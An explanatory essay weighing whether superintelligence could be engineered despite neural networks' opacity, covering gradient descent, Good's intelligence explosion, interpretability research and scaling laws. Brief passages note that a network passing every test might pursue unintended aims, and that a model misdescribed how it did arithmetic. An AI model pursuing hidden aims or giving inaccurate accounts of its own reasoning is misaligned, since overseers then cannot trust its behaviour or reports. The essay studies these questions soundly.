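# Whether superintelligence could be engineered deliberately when neural networks are opaque

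## The argument from opacity, premise by premise

Sceptics use the argument from opacity to cast doubt on superintelligence, meaning AI systems that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Today's most capable AI systems are neural networks, and their builders cannot explain how they produce their abilities. The sceptics reason that nobody can deliberately improve something that nobody understands. That would leave only trial and error like that of biological evolution, which they say nobody will have the computing power to repeat. Some point to genetics, where biologists can read the human genome but still cannot engineer a superintelligent human.

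### Architecture, weights and training

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. A large network has billions of them. People write the network's architecture, the fixed plan for which calculations happen, in what order, and on how many numbers, but they don't write the weights. Training sets those, usually by gradient descent, which works out for every weight at once which small change would lower the network's error, and then makes that change.

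A model with two weights is small enough to train by hand. Suppose it predicts how many minutes a delivery will take from the distance in kilometres and the number of stops. Its architecture multiplies the distance by the first weight and the number of stops by the second, then adds the results. The weights start at 1 and 3. In the training data, a delivery of 2 kilometres with 1 stop took 10 minutes. The model predicts 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 5 minutes, so the error is −5 and the squared error is 25.

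One step of gradient descent requires the slope of the squared error with respect to each weight. Calculus gives this slope as twice the miss, times the input that the weight multiplies. The slope is 2 × (−5) × 2 = −20 for the first weight and 2 × (−5) × 1 = −10 for the second. A negative slope means that raising the weight lowers the error. The programmer has picked a step size, say 0.05, and we subtract the step size times the slope from each weight. This moves the first weight from 1 to 2 and the second from 3 to 3.5. The new prediction is 2 × 2 + 3.5 × 1 = 7.5 minutes, and the squared error has fallen from 25 to 6.25. Training a real network means repeating this step many times, on a great many examples.

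The programmer chose the plan, the data, the measure of error and the step size, but nobody chose the weight of two minutes per kilometre, which came from the arithmetic. We can at least see what a weight stands for in a model this small, but in a large network, where each layer's results feed into the next, a single weight has no such plain meaning.

Developers train large language models by the same kind of procedure, using text instead of deliveries. The error measures how badly the network predicted the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers then train the network further to make it useful. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) calls next-token prediction a deceptively simple objective, given that the resulting systems show forms of abstraction, planning and multistep problem-solving that their creators do not fully understand.

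### Good's argument from machine design

The sceptics target a short passage in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits Good with the basic argument but replaces "design" with the looser verb "create", so that each generation of machines creates more intelligent ones.

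A machine that is better than humans at design can make something better than humans could design. This implies that the machine can make something better than itself, but only if it was the best that human designers could do. If people trained the machine and never designed the parts that make it intelligent, being a better designer than they are helps it much less. It would have to be better than they are at producing machines the way it was produced.

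Good's definition also doesn't fix the size of the steps. If the first improvement were worth 10 points on some scale, the next 5, the next 2.5 and so on, the total would never pass 20. In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, an essay for the *New Yorker*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2021) similarly thinks the argument rests mostly on the definition, as in St Anselm's proof that God exists because God is by definition the greatest being imaginable. He suggests that a person with an IQ of 300 might be able to raise other people's to 200 and no further, which would be wonderful, but the improvement would stop there.

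His other example is the compiler, a program that translates code written by people into instructions for a machine. A programmer who writes a better compiler can run it on its own source code to get a faster copy, but running that copy on the same source code produces the same program again. Chiang points out that all later progress in compilers came from human programmers. This is a fair warning against assuming that a program run on itself must keep improving. But a compiler only translates the source code it receives, while Good's machine would write new source code, so the example leaves out the ability in dispute. Chiang grants that his essay doesn't prove an intelligence explosion impossible.

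Good wrote of designing an ultraintelligent machine, but he expected part of it to be trained, as today's networks are. He said that people would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both to design the machine, which is close to what the sceptics now say. In the same paper, he expected it to contain a vast artificial neural network that would learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does. He thought its builders might not need a detailed knowledge of meaning, because the network would largely take care of that if they chose its parameters well, which they would do by successive approximation. He also sketched a learning rule in which a connection between two artificial neurons would have a small chance of growing one step stronger when it helped to activate or inhibit a neuron, and a small chance of growing one step weaker after a period of disuse. A person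 would write this rule, but the connection strengths would come from training.

Good also expected opacity. In a note to an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) remarked that we would tend to credit a machine with a judgement when it made a decision whose logic its designers did not fully understand, and that reinforcement was liable to produce such decisions. His plan in that essay for reaching greater machine intelligence relied mostly on size and money. He proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, then one with that of a baby Newton for a further small percentage. This last machine would be educated, taught its own construction, and asked to design a larger and far more economical machine. He gave no real grounds for these costs, and he guessed it would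 all happen in 1978. Opacity is also a problem for this plan, because if nobody knows how a trained network works, nobody can fully teach it its own construction.

### The argument in numbered form

Laid out in steps, the argument from opacity runs as follows.

1. Capable neural networks are opaque: nobody has an account of how their weights produce their abilities.
2. Making a system more intelligent by design requires understanding how its intelligence works.
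3. Without design, only evolution-like search remains: making random variants, testing them and keeping the best, with no information on which direction to change.
4. Such a search needs far more computation than anyone will have.
5. So nobody can engineer superintelligence deliberately.

This is a composite. Different people have held different pieces of it, and none of the writers below defends the whole chain.

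Premise 1 has the broadest support. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reviews interpretability research, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, and finds only partial explanations, for processes simpler than the high-level abilities that make these systems interesting. According to *Automation Without Understanding*, there is still no systematic mathematical theory of how large networks form internal concepts or which kinds of reasoning will emerge at a given scale. The same paper notes that a system trained to continue text has disproved an eighty-year-old conjecture, so opacity evidently did not prevent people from building a system that capable.

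The premise is that neural networks are opaque now, but the conclusion is about the future, so the argument also needs a reason to think the opacity will last. Chiang offers a saying credited to the IBM engineer Emerson Pugh, roughly that any brain simple enough for its owner to understand would leave its owner too simple to understand it. His evidence is the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists have sequenced its genome, traced the cell divisions behind each of its 959 body cells and mapped every connection among its 302 neurons, and they still do not completely understand its behaviour. This is good evidence that a complete map is not yet an explanation, but weaker evidence that the explanation will never come. Pugh's saying is about one brain understanding itself, and later in the same essay Chiang argues, quite persuasively, that civilisations solve problems no individual could because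 people build on each other's tools.

jpaulson, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, defended Premise 2 bluntly in *The first AI probably won't be very smart* (2014). He argued that being able to read its own source code would not enable an AI to improve it, since people can buy a readout of their own DNA but have not used it to start an intelligence explosion. Chiang is more careful. He acknowledges that some people think one can raise a system's intelligence without fully understanding it, and he describes them as believing in hidden "intelligence knobs", but he doubts that there are many good candidates. He examines hardware speed. If a program as able as an average human programmer ran a hundred times faster for a year, it might nearly write Windows XP in those hundred person-years, but nothing guarantees a breakthrough in AI research. He seems right about speed, but his argument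 does not address the other obvious candidates, more training data and a larger network, and Good had already turned to network size in 1962.

Commenters under jpaulson's post saw a problem with the word "understanding". One of them observed that someone who builds racing-car engines doesn't need to know about the quantum effects that make his metals strong, and said he would still rather drive that man's engine than one designed by a room full of physicists. The engine builder does understand pistons and fuel, so the example shows only that a fairly coarse understanding can be enough. Another commenter said that most people he knew define understanding a thing as being able to build it. On that definition premise 2 is true but useless, because anyone who managed to build a smarter system would count as having understood it, and premise 1 would then be false.

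Premise 3 appears in the same thread, where a participant thought it very likely that an evolutionary algorithm would design the first general AI, because humans could not design one directly. He thought evolution produced good designs, and he was not arguing that general AI was impossible.

Premise 4 is about the computation needed to find a brain by evolution. The thread gives only a figure for simulating one brain neuron by neuron, which takes far less. jpaulson cited a simulation in which one of the world's largest computers took 40 minutes to reproduce one second of brain activity, which is 2,400 times slower than the brain itself. A commenter corrected him, noting that the simulation covered only 1 per cent of the neocortex. If the computation grows in proportion, the same computer would run the whole neocortex at 1/240,000 of natural speed.

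Later sceptics on the forum have argued that opacity would also hinder AI systems trying to improve themselves. A "seed AI" is a hypothetical program that understands its own code and rewrites it to become more intelligent. They argue that such a program would have little to work with if its abilities were stored in billions of weights that were never neatly organised. They therefore expect slower progress, but they do not infer premise 5, and they allow that AI systems could still help to train better successors.

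### Three senses of "deliberately"

"By design" in premise 2 and "deliberately" in premise 5 look like the same idea. There are at least three ideas here:

- **Expected improvement.** Someone aims at more capability and uses a method that they have good reason to expect will deliver it.
- **Known mechanism.** Someone knows in advance how the change will produce the new ability.
- **Chosen aims.** Someone chooses what the resulting system will try to do.

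The delivery model shows how the first two differ. Suppose roadworks have slowed every kilometre of the route, and a programmer raises the first weight by hand for that reason. This is engineering by mechanism, which means changing a system because one knows how the changed part produces the ability. Now suppose she tries three step sizes, checks each resulting model on deliveries it has not seen, and keeps the most accurate without knowing why it won. This is engineering by result, which means changing a system and keeping what tests better. Gradient descent itself also gives expected improvement. She had good reason to think the update would lower the error, even without a theory of traffic, and it did.

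Premise 1 rules out only a known mechanism, so it is compatible with a laboratory having a reliable recipe for more capable networks but no idea why the recipe works.

Premise 2 is close to true by definition if "by design" means with a known mechanism. Read as a claim about expected improvement, it is a bold empirical claim that one dependable method would refute, even if nobody could explain why the method worked. The relevant kind of method is what Chalmers calls "extendible", one that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems.

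Premise 3 needs the opposite reading of "design". If "design" means a known mechanism, other methods remain without it. One is gradient descent, which is not blind, because it calculates which way to adjust every weight. Another is guided search, in which a person or an AI system proposes variants they have reason to expect will work. The premise becomes plausible only if "without design" means without any method that people have reason to expect will work, apart from evolution-like search, which premise 4 is meant to rule out.

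Premise 4 is about an amount of computation and does not depend on how the word is defined. It matters only if premise 3 holds.

If the conclusion in premise 5 is about known mechanism, it would establish little. It would still be true if a company set out to train a superintelligence and succeeded without knowing how it worked. Sceptics who want to say that this will not happen need to use expected improvement throughout the argument, so they cannot rely on the easy version of premise 2. They have to show, from the record of what people have done with networks they don't understand, that no method of improving such networks will take AI past human level.

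The premises all concern capability and leave out whether the machine would have the aims its developers chose. Good distinguished the two as early as 1959, when he predicted the explosion in the report *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* and then wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. His 1965 paper calls the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Opacity may well be a bigger obstacle to choosing a machine's aims than to making it capable. A developer can mark a network's answers to a mathematics exam without knowing how it found them, but a network that behaves well in every test may be pursuing any of several aims that lead to the same behaviour in those tests.

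## What is opaque in a neural network and what is not

According to premise 1, nobody can explain how a capable network's weights produce its abilities. But people understand its architecture, training program and training data much better.

### Code, data and weights

People write the training program and the architecture, and other people can read them. A competent programmer can explain what any line does. One line multiplies two tables of numbers, another works out the slopes, and the next takes the step. This code is much longer than the delivery model's, but it is the same kind of code.

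Developers can inspect training data but can't read all of it. Suppose a training set holds ten trillion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, every day, would need roughly 228,000 years to finish. Developers can still search, count and sample the data, so they can find out whether it contains a particular text. But reading samples won't tell them which texts gave the network a particular ability.

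The developer can also print the exact value of any weight, but a printout of numbers contains no reasons. We could interpret the first weight in the delivery model as minutes per kilometre because it multiplied an input that a person had chosen and named. In a large language model, most weights multiply activations, the intermediate numbers the network calculates between input and output, which nobody has named. A weight has a plain meaning only if the activation it multiplies has one, and the activation usually doesn't.

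### Superposition

Many neurons (the units whose activity these numbers measure) respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts, though researchers have found some in image-recognition networks that appear to stand for just one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes this mixing as a major obstacle to understanding language models. The usual explanation, which the paper also gives, is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. Researchers call this superposition.

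Two neurons are enough to show how it works. Suppose a network has to keep track of three concepts, bridges, cheese and Tuesdays, with only two activations. We can treat the two activations as the coordinates of a point on a sheet of paper, and give each concept a direction, like three spokes of a wheel 120 degrees apart:

- bridges: (1, 0)
- cheese: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Tuesdays: (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies each of the point's coordinates by the concept's matching coordinate, adds the two results, and counts anything negative as zero. When the text is about cheese, the point is at (−0.5, 0.87). Cheese then scores 1, while bridges and Tuesdays both score −0.5, which counts as zero. If the text is about both bridges and cheese, the point moves to (0.5, 0.87). Those two concepts score only 0.5 each, but Tuesdays still scores zero, so the layer identifies the right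 concepts. If all three concepts are present, the point lands on (0, 0) and every score is zero, so the layer detects none of them. The scheme works only when few concepts are present at once, which is true of most text.

The first neuron takes part in all three concepts, and a reading of −0.5 from it alone could mean cheese or Tuesdays. Even with only two neurons, nobody could work out what this network represents by studying them one at a time.

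Real networks have far more than two coordinates. This leaves room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other, so concepts interfere with each other much less than they do with only two. It is a hypothesis that networks store concepts as directions, and another that they store more directions than they have dimensions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) present both as hypotheses in *Scaling Monosemanticity* and build their method on them.

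### Extracting features

If concepts are directions, researchers should be able to recover those directions from a large sample of activations. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the original network's activations.

1. Run the language model on a lot of text and record the activations at one layer.
2. Feed each set of activations into the autoencoder, which turns it into scores on a much longer list of candidate directions, called features. Negative scores become zero.
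3. Rebuild the original activations by adding up the feature directions, each multiplied by its score.
4. Adjust the autoencoder by gradient descent to make the rebuilt activations accurate while keeping the scores small.

If every direction has length one, the quantity that training lowers is

(squared error of the rebuilt activations) + λ × (sum of all the scores),

where λ is a number the researchers choose. The second term matters most. Take the cheese point, (−0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder could rebuild it from a "left" direction with a score of 0.5 and an "up" direction with a score of 0.87, which sum to 1.37. It could also use the cheese direction alone, with a score of 1. Both are accurate, but the second is cheaper, so training favours the direction that stands for a concept.

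Templeton and colleagues did this to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with autoencoders of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. Some were very specific. One responded to both descriptions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, though the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Turning features up or down changed the model's output in ways that fitted their labels. This is better evidence than the labels alone because it shows that the model uses those directions.

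The rebuilt activations missed up to 35 per cent of the variation in the originals. In the largest autoencoder, 65 per cent of the features, or about 22 million, never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. The researchers called their set of features incomplete and said they had no rigorous way to check whether it faithfully captured the model's calculations.

Later tests were harsher. A Google DeepMind team wanted to know whether the features helped with a practical job, recognising harmful intent in kinds of prompt that differed from the training examples. They underperformed. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research*, reported this and, as the title announces, gave the line of work a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that the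 features looked promising for jobs such as spotting poor-quality datasets, until simple methods without autoencoders did about as well. (Two of the DeepMind researchers worked on this paper too, so it isn't fully independent confirmation.)

These results are evidence against the hope that autoencoders had split the network into its real concepts, because harmful intent should then have been easy to pick out. The features could still be meaningful, since a simple classifier may be enough for someone who already knows which concept to look for and has labelled examples.

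Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to check the features against. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this problem by using synthetic data built from known features. The autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of them. Synthetic data may differ from a real network's activations in ways that matter, but I think this is the most worrying of the negative results, because recovering the true features is the one thing the method is supposed to do.

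### Tracing a calculation

A list of concepts wouldn't explain an ability, because researchers also need to know how the concepts affect one another between the question and the answer. The language models discussed here have two kinds of layer: attention layers, which move information from one place in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons, which process the information at each place. Ameisen and colleagues developed a way to trace calculations through the multilayer perceptrons.

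The researchers first train a large set of features to imitate the multilayer perceptrons, then replace the perceptrons with these features. The result is a "replacement model" whose parts people can try to label. For a given prompt, they hold the attention layers fixed and add a correction so that the replacement's output exactly matches the original's. Because the attention layers are fixed, the input to each feature is simply the sum of contributions from earlier features. The researchers draw a graph with an arrow for each contribution and remove the ones that hardly affect the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the features while losing a fifth of the explained behaviour. They label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate each one. Finally, they suppress some of the features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

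One of their examples is Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. The graph shows two parallel calculations. One works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The other estimates that the sum is near 92. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit while keeping the rough estimate. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. Asking a model how it does a sum can't replace this work, because the same group found in a companion study that the model's description of how it added had little to do with the method it used.

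How much of the model does such a graph cover? There are several answers.

- With the features in place of the original parts and no corrections, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token half the time. The researchers had left out the easy cases, where the original model was more than 80 per cent confident, and the cases it got wrong.
- In a representative graph for that model, 61 per cent of the influence on the answer could be traced all the way back to the words of the prompt. A more lenient score, which gives credit for partly explained steps, was 80 per cent. The rest came from the corrections, which nobody can interpret.
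- When the researchers altered a feature, the replacement predicted the effects one layer later fairly well, but its errors grew over the following layers.

The method fails on some prompts. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model three dates and asked which was the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered B because B was marked as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention layers. When a request for malicious software contained scrambled capital letters, almost every node on the scrambled words was an uninterpretable correction. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added a way to explain where attention goes, so at least the first gap was a limitation of one method, and researchers are now working on it.

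Labelling features is also unreliable, even in arithmetic, where the researchers could check every feature against all the two-digit sums. They at first labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" when it actually represented "6 plus 9". They wondered how much worse such mistakes must be when the features concern something vague, such as the subtly different ways of refusing a request.

### Reading the words a model is disposed to say

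Circuit tracing shares the autoencoder's weaknesses to some degree, because it depends on similar learned features. A newer method from Anthropic, described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), doesn't train features. It starts from the words in the model's vocabulary and finds the direction that corresponds to each.

The Jacobian lens is a method for finding which words a set of activations generally disposes a model to produce. It uses slopes, as gradient descent does, but with respect to activations instead of weights. For each layer, researchers calculate how a small change in each activation would alter the scores of possible words at that point in the text and later on. A table of these slopes is called a Jacobian. They average the table over a thousand prompts, which removes most of what is peculiar to any one prompt. They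 then multiply a new set of activations by the averaged table and pass the result through the model's own final step to get a ranked list of words.

The lists contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" ranks high on the list in Claude Sonnet 4.5's middle layers. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the ant direction and changed nothing else, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 questions that needed an unstated middle step, choosing the replacements at random from the same category. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that fitted the replacement in 54 per cent of trials, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70 per cent.

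Swapping the spider direction, the middle step, took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly. This should happen if the model works out the animal first and the number of legs afterwards, so it is evidence against the possibility that the spider direction partly encodes the number 8.

About 25 of these word directions are active at any moment, and they account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. Their effect on behaviour can be disproportionately large. When the researchers split the model's representation of a concept into a part made of word directions and a remainder, the word part had only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation. Swapping the word part for that of another concept put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5 per cent.

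Still, much of what a model does doesn't depend on these word directions. When the researchers removed the most active ones across many layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. In another test, the model read a Spanish passage while the researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. It then named the wrong language and gave "Bonjour" as that language's word for hello, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Anthropic lists fluent speech, grammar and the recall of simple facts among the abilities that don't depend on these directions, so the lens is of little use for studying how a model does them.

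Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the method. It finds only concepts whose name is a single token. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connects them. Some lists make no sense, and the researchers can't tell in advance which tasks will use the word directions.

Anthropic invited outside scientists to comment. One of them was Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and co-wrote its negative results. In Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), he reports that his team reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from a different developer. The findings are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of Claude. Nanda isn't convinced of all the details, and he expects the lens to produce many false positives and miss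 important things. He would not be surprised if it failed to help in any given investigation, though he adds that basically no existing method is reliable enough to rule that out.

### The worm and Pugh's saying

*Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* uses the example of a worm to argue that this kind of work will not get much further, since in 2021 a full map of the worm's neurons had still not explained its behaviour. Chiang suspects we will need most of the human brain's estimated 86 billion neurons to understand the worm's 302, and concludes that this ratio doesn't bode well for understanding ourselves.

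But the worm is much harder to experiment on than a neural network. A wiring map shows which neurons connect, while a network's weights also give the exact strength of every connection. A researcher can record every activation as the network runs. She can copy the network, pause it halfway through a calculation, change only one direction, and run it again from the same point. If she also fixes the software and any random choices, the second run differs from the first only because of her change. To do the spider experiment on an animal, she would have to replace one thought with another partway through and compare the result with what the same animal would have done at that moment without the swap. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who study consciousness, write in their commentary that this kind of swap remains a dream in their field.

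Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released its method for models whose weights are public. With the resulting software, *circuit-tracer*, anyone with a suitable model can do such experiments by setting a feature to any value and watching the output change.

This makes the worm a weaker basis for forecasting, but it doesn't refute Chiang's more modest point that a complete map is not an explanation. Neural networks support that point, since researchers have had perfect access to their weights from the start and have produced only partial graphs and lists of words.

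Chiang's ratio of about 285 million human neurons to each worm neuron is less persuasive, because it is a guess about how hard understanding is, and counting parts is a poor way to measure that. Engineers understand processors with billions of transistors because the same few kinds of block recur, and one explanation covers all the copies. They designed processors that way, but nobody designed a network's weights to be easy to follow, so it matters whether training produces reusable parts anyway.

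There is some evidence that one explanation can cover several behaviours. Gurnee and colleagues took prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and made the same swap inside the model for each, for instance replacing its representation of France with that of China. If the model had a separate representation of France for each kind of question, one swap shouldn't have worked for all of them. They also tested months, animals and number words, for a total of 192 swaps. The new answer became the model's top answer in 76 cases, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked well for countries and badly for number words. So some explanations do cover several behaviours at once, but this one failed about half the time even at double strength.

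Pugh's saying is about a brain understanding itself, but the people who study a neural network are separate from it. They can also hand some of the work to machines, as Templeton and colleagues did when they had Claude 3 Opus grade how well their labels fitted the features. Whether an AI system could understand its own weights is a separate question, and closer to the case Pugh had in mind.

### How much of premise 1 stands

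Premise 1 is too strong if taken literally. Researchers can explain part of the mechanism behind some abilities, and they have tested these explanations by changing the mechanism and predicting the result. The two-digit sum and the spider's legs are small examples, but they come from commercial models.

The weaker claim that nobody can explain most of what a capable network does is well supported. Existing explanations are partial and mostly concern selected prompts. There is also no agreed measure of how much of a network people understand. The scores above measure different things on different models, so we can't extrapolate from them to predict when people will understand the rest, and claiming that they never will would be just as unjustified.

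The explanations also tend to come after the abilities they explain. Anthropic's researchers worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds after it had already learned to add in training. Developers have begun to use some of this work in training, but nobody needed the account of addition to produce the ability. Haiku's developers needed the training program, the architecture and the data, which people can read or at least inspect.

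## Improving a system without understanding it

In 2012 the AI researcher Igor Aleksander defended a strong form of premise 2. He argued that people can't design a machine more intelligent than themselves unless they fully understand themselves and have a finished psychology of human thought. He was writing in a journal symposium on Chalmers's paper about the singularity, and Chalmers doubted in his reply that anyone needs to know that much. Chalmers suggested that researchers might copy a human brain into a computer by brute force, with little theoretical understanding, and work out the theory later by experimenting on the copy. They might also use machine learning or artificial evolution, which could reach intelligence by a very different route from humans.

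The copied brain is the weaker of these answers because Premise 2 is about making a working system more intelligent. The copy would think about as well as the original, so it would show only that people can match human intelligence without understanding it.

### Extendible methods

Chalmers had already argued for that further step in 2010. In that paper, Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. His argument goes:

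1. If there is AI, an extendible method will have produced it.
2. If an extendible method produced it, people will soon afterwards have the capacity to extend that method.
3. Extending the method will yield AI+.
4. So if there is AI, there will soon afterwards be AI+, unless something keeps people from using their capacities.

"Soon" here means within decades, and the exception covers disasters, shortages and a decision not to continue. Steps 2 and 3 follow directly from the definition of "extendible", as Chalmers points out, so only step 1 is open to dispute.

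Brain emulation, the brute-force copying described above, is not obviously extendible, because once a copy is accurate, making it more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Biological reproduction isn't obviously extendible either. Chalmers thinks emulation would still help, because researchers could speed up the copies, modify them and study them until they found an extendible method. He expects artificial evolution to be extendible, and machine learning too, since people could improve the learning algorithm or let the learning run further.

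Someone can extend machine learning in this way by changing the training program, the size of the network or the amount of data, without knowing what any weight means. If step 1 is true of machine learning and "by design" means expected improvement, premise 2 is false.

In 2010 the evidence for step 1 was thin. Chalmers relied largely on how quickly computing products become obsolete, but a method could improve steadily up to human level and then stall. He mentions that this might happen because human intelligence is the highest possible, because it is a local peak with no easy path to anything higher, or because people's capacity to create intelligence runs out at exactly that point. He finds none of these very plausible, and it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had happened to reach the limit of what is possible.

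The coincidence is less strange for a network that learns from human writing, because its training data links the method to the human level. This is a reason to expect slower progress near that level, but it doesn't prove that progress will slow. But a network that could reproduce the work of specialists in every field would know more than any one of them.

Chalmers also has two replies to the worry about a local peak. The first is that intelligent systems can vary in an enormous number of ways, which makes it less likely that none of them leads to improvement. The second is that designers can skip small steps by spotting a promising kind of system far from the current one and moving straight to it. The first reply doesn't depend on understanding the system, but opacity weakens the second, since it is hard to spot a distant improvement to something you don't understand.

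### McDermott's objection

In *Theorem (informal statement)*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (2012) made the much stronger claim that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly.

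Suppose a van has to visit 20 addresses, and the dispatcher asks whether any route is shorter than 100 kilometres. Adding up the length of a proposed route takes a moment. A program that tried every order would have to check about 2.4 quintillion routes (20 × 19 × 18 × ... × 1), and one more address would multiply that by 21. Cleverer programs do far better, but nobody has found one that is guaranteed to stay quick as the number of addresses grows. Most computer scientists think no such program exists, which would mean that P and NP are different classes, though nobody has proved it. The route problem is one of the hardest in NP because a quick method for it would yield a quick method for every other problem in NP.

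McDermott defined an extendible method strictly. Each round of improvement had to produce a program that could quickly solve every solvable problem up to a certain size in one of these hardest classes, and that size had to grow from round to round. Such a method would amount to a quick way of solving the hardest problems in NP, so it can't exist if P ≠ NP.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who defended the possibility of an intelligence explosion, replied that P probably differs from NP but that this hardly matters, because an intelligence explosion requires only a program that improves until it vastly outperforms humans. According to Muehlhauser, McDermott agreed with this rebuttal.

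The rebuttal is good because people can't quickly solve every large route problem either. The dispatcher settles for a route that is short enough, and a machine could find a shorter one every day without ever finding the shortest. A limit on solving every case exactly therefore doesn't keep machines near human level.

McDermott objected in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers* (2012) that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that his argument requires only a small, finite extension, enough to get from human level to somewhat above it. He thought more intelligent systems would keep finding new and better methods, and he did not expect any single method to go all the way to superintelligence.

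This saves the argument from McDermott's objection, but an extendible method alone gets us only to AI+. Going beyond AI+ depends on a different claim about how much better each generation would be at designing the next.

### Scale as an "intelligence knob"

Chiang doubted that there are any "intelligence knobs" to turn, and the only candidate he examined was speed. An essay in reply, *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, names computation as the main knob, though its author claims only modest expertise. Researchers can give a network more computation without understanding the result.

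The essay also objects that the steps in Chiang's example are too large. If it is hard to imagine a person with an IQ of 300 raising someone else's to 350, the essay suggests imagining an increase to 301 and repeating the process fifty times. This isn't persuasive, since the fiftieth step may be much harder than the first. The claim about computation is more persuasive, partly because people have tested it. In 2010, Chalmers thought that the main bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so he would not have expected the claim to hold.

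Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models to find out how best to use a fixed amount of computation. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion weights and were trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one experiment, the researchers chose nine amounts of computation and trained networks of different sizes with each. For each amount, a network of intermediate size did best. Smaller networks did worse, and so did larger ones, because a larger network uses up the computation after seeing less text.

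They also fitted a formula to all the results, a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the network's average error per token over a lot of text, N is its number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The error on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives an error of 0, a half gives 0.69 and a tenth gives 2.30.

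E is the error that even an ideal predictor would make, because people don't write predictably. The second term is the extra error from having a network of limited size, and the third is the extra error from limited training on limited text. The researchers estimated all five constants from the data, and none of the constants describes what goes on inside the network.

To test their results, Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla, a network with 70 billion weights, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. A later re-estimate of the constants in their loss formula gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

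- 70 billion to the power 0.3478 is about 5,915, and 482.01 divided by that is 0.0815.
- 1.4 trillion to the power 0.3658 is about 27,740, and 2085.43 divided by that is 0.0752.
- The error is 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739.

Making the network ten times larger and training it on ten times as much text shrinks the size term by a factor of 10 to the power 0.3478, or about 2.23, and the data term by a factor of about 2.32. The error falls to 1.8862. The original 2022 constants, unrounded, give a lower error both before and after the change, but a fall of similar size.

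| Constants | Weights and tokens | E | Size term | Data term | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.8172 | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
| 2024 | 700 billion, 14 trillion | 1.8172 | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 1.8862 |
| 2022 | 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.6934 | 0.0852 | 0.1423 | 1.9209 |
| 2022 | 700 billion, 14 trillion | 1.6934 | 0.0390 | 0.0738 | 1.8062 |

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations (FLOP), which is about 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla and a hundred times that for the larger network.

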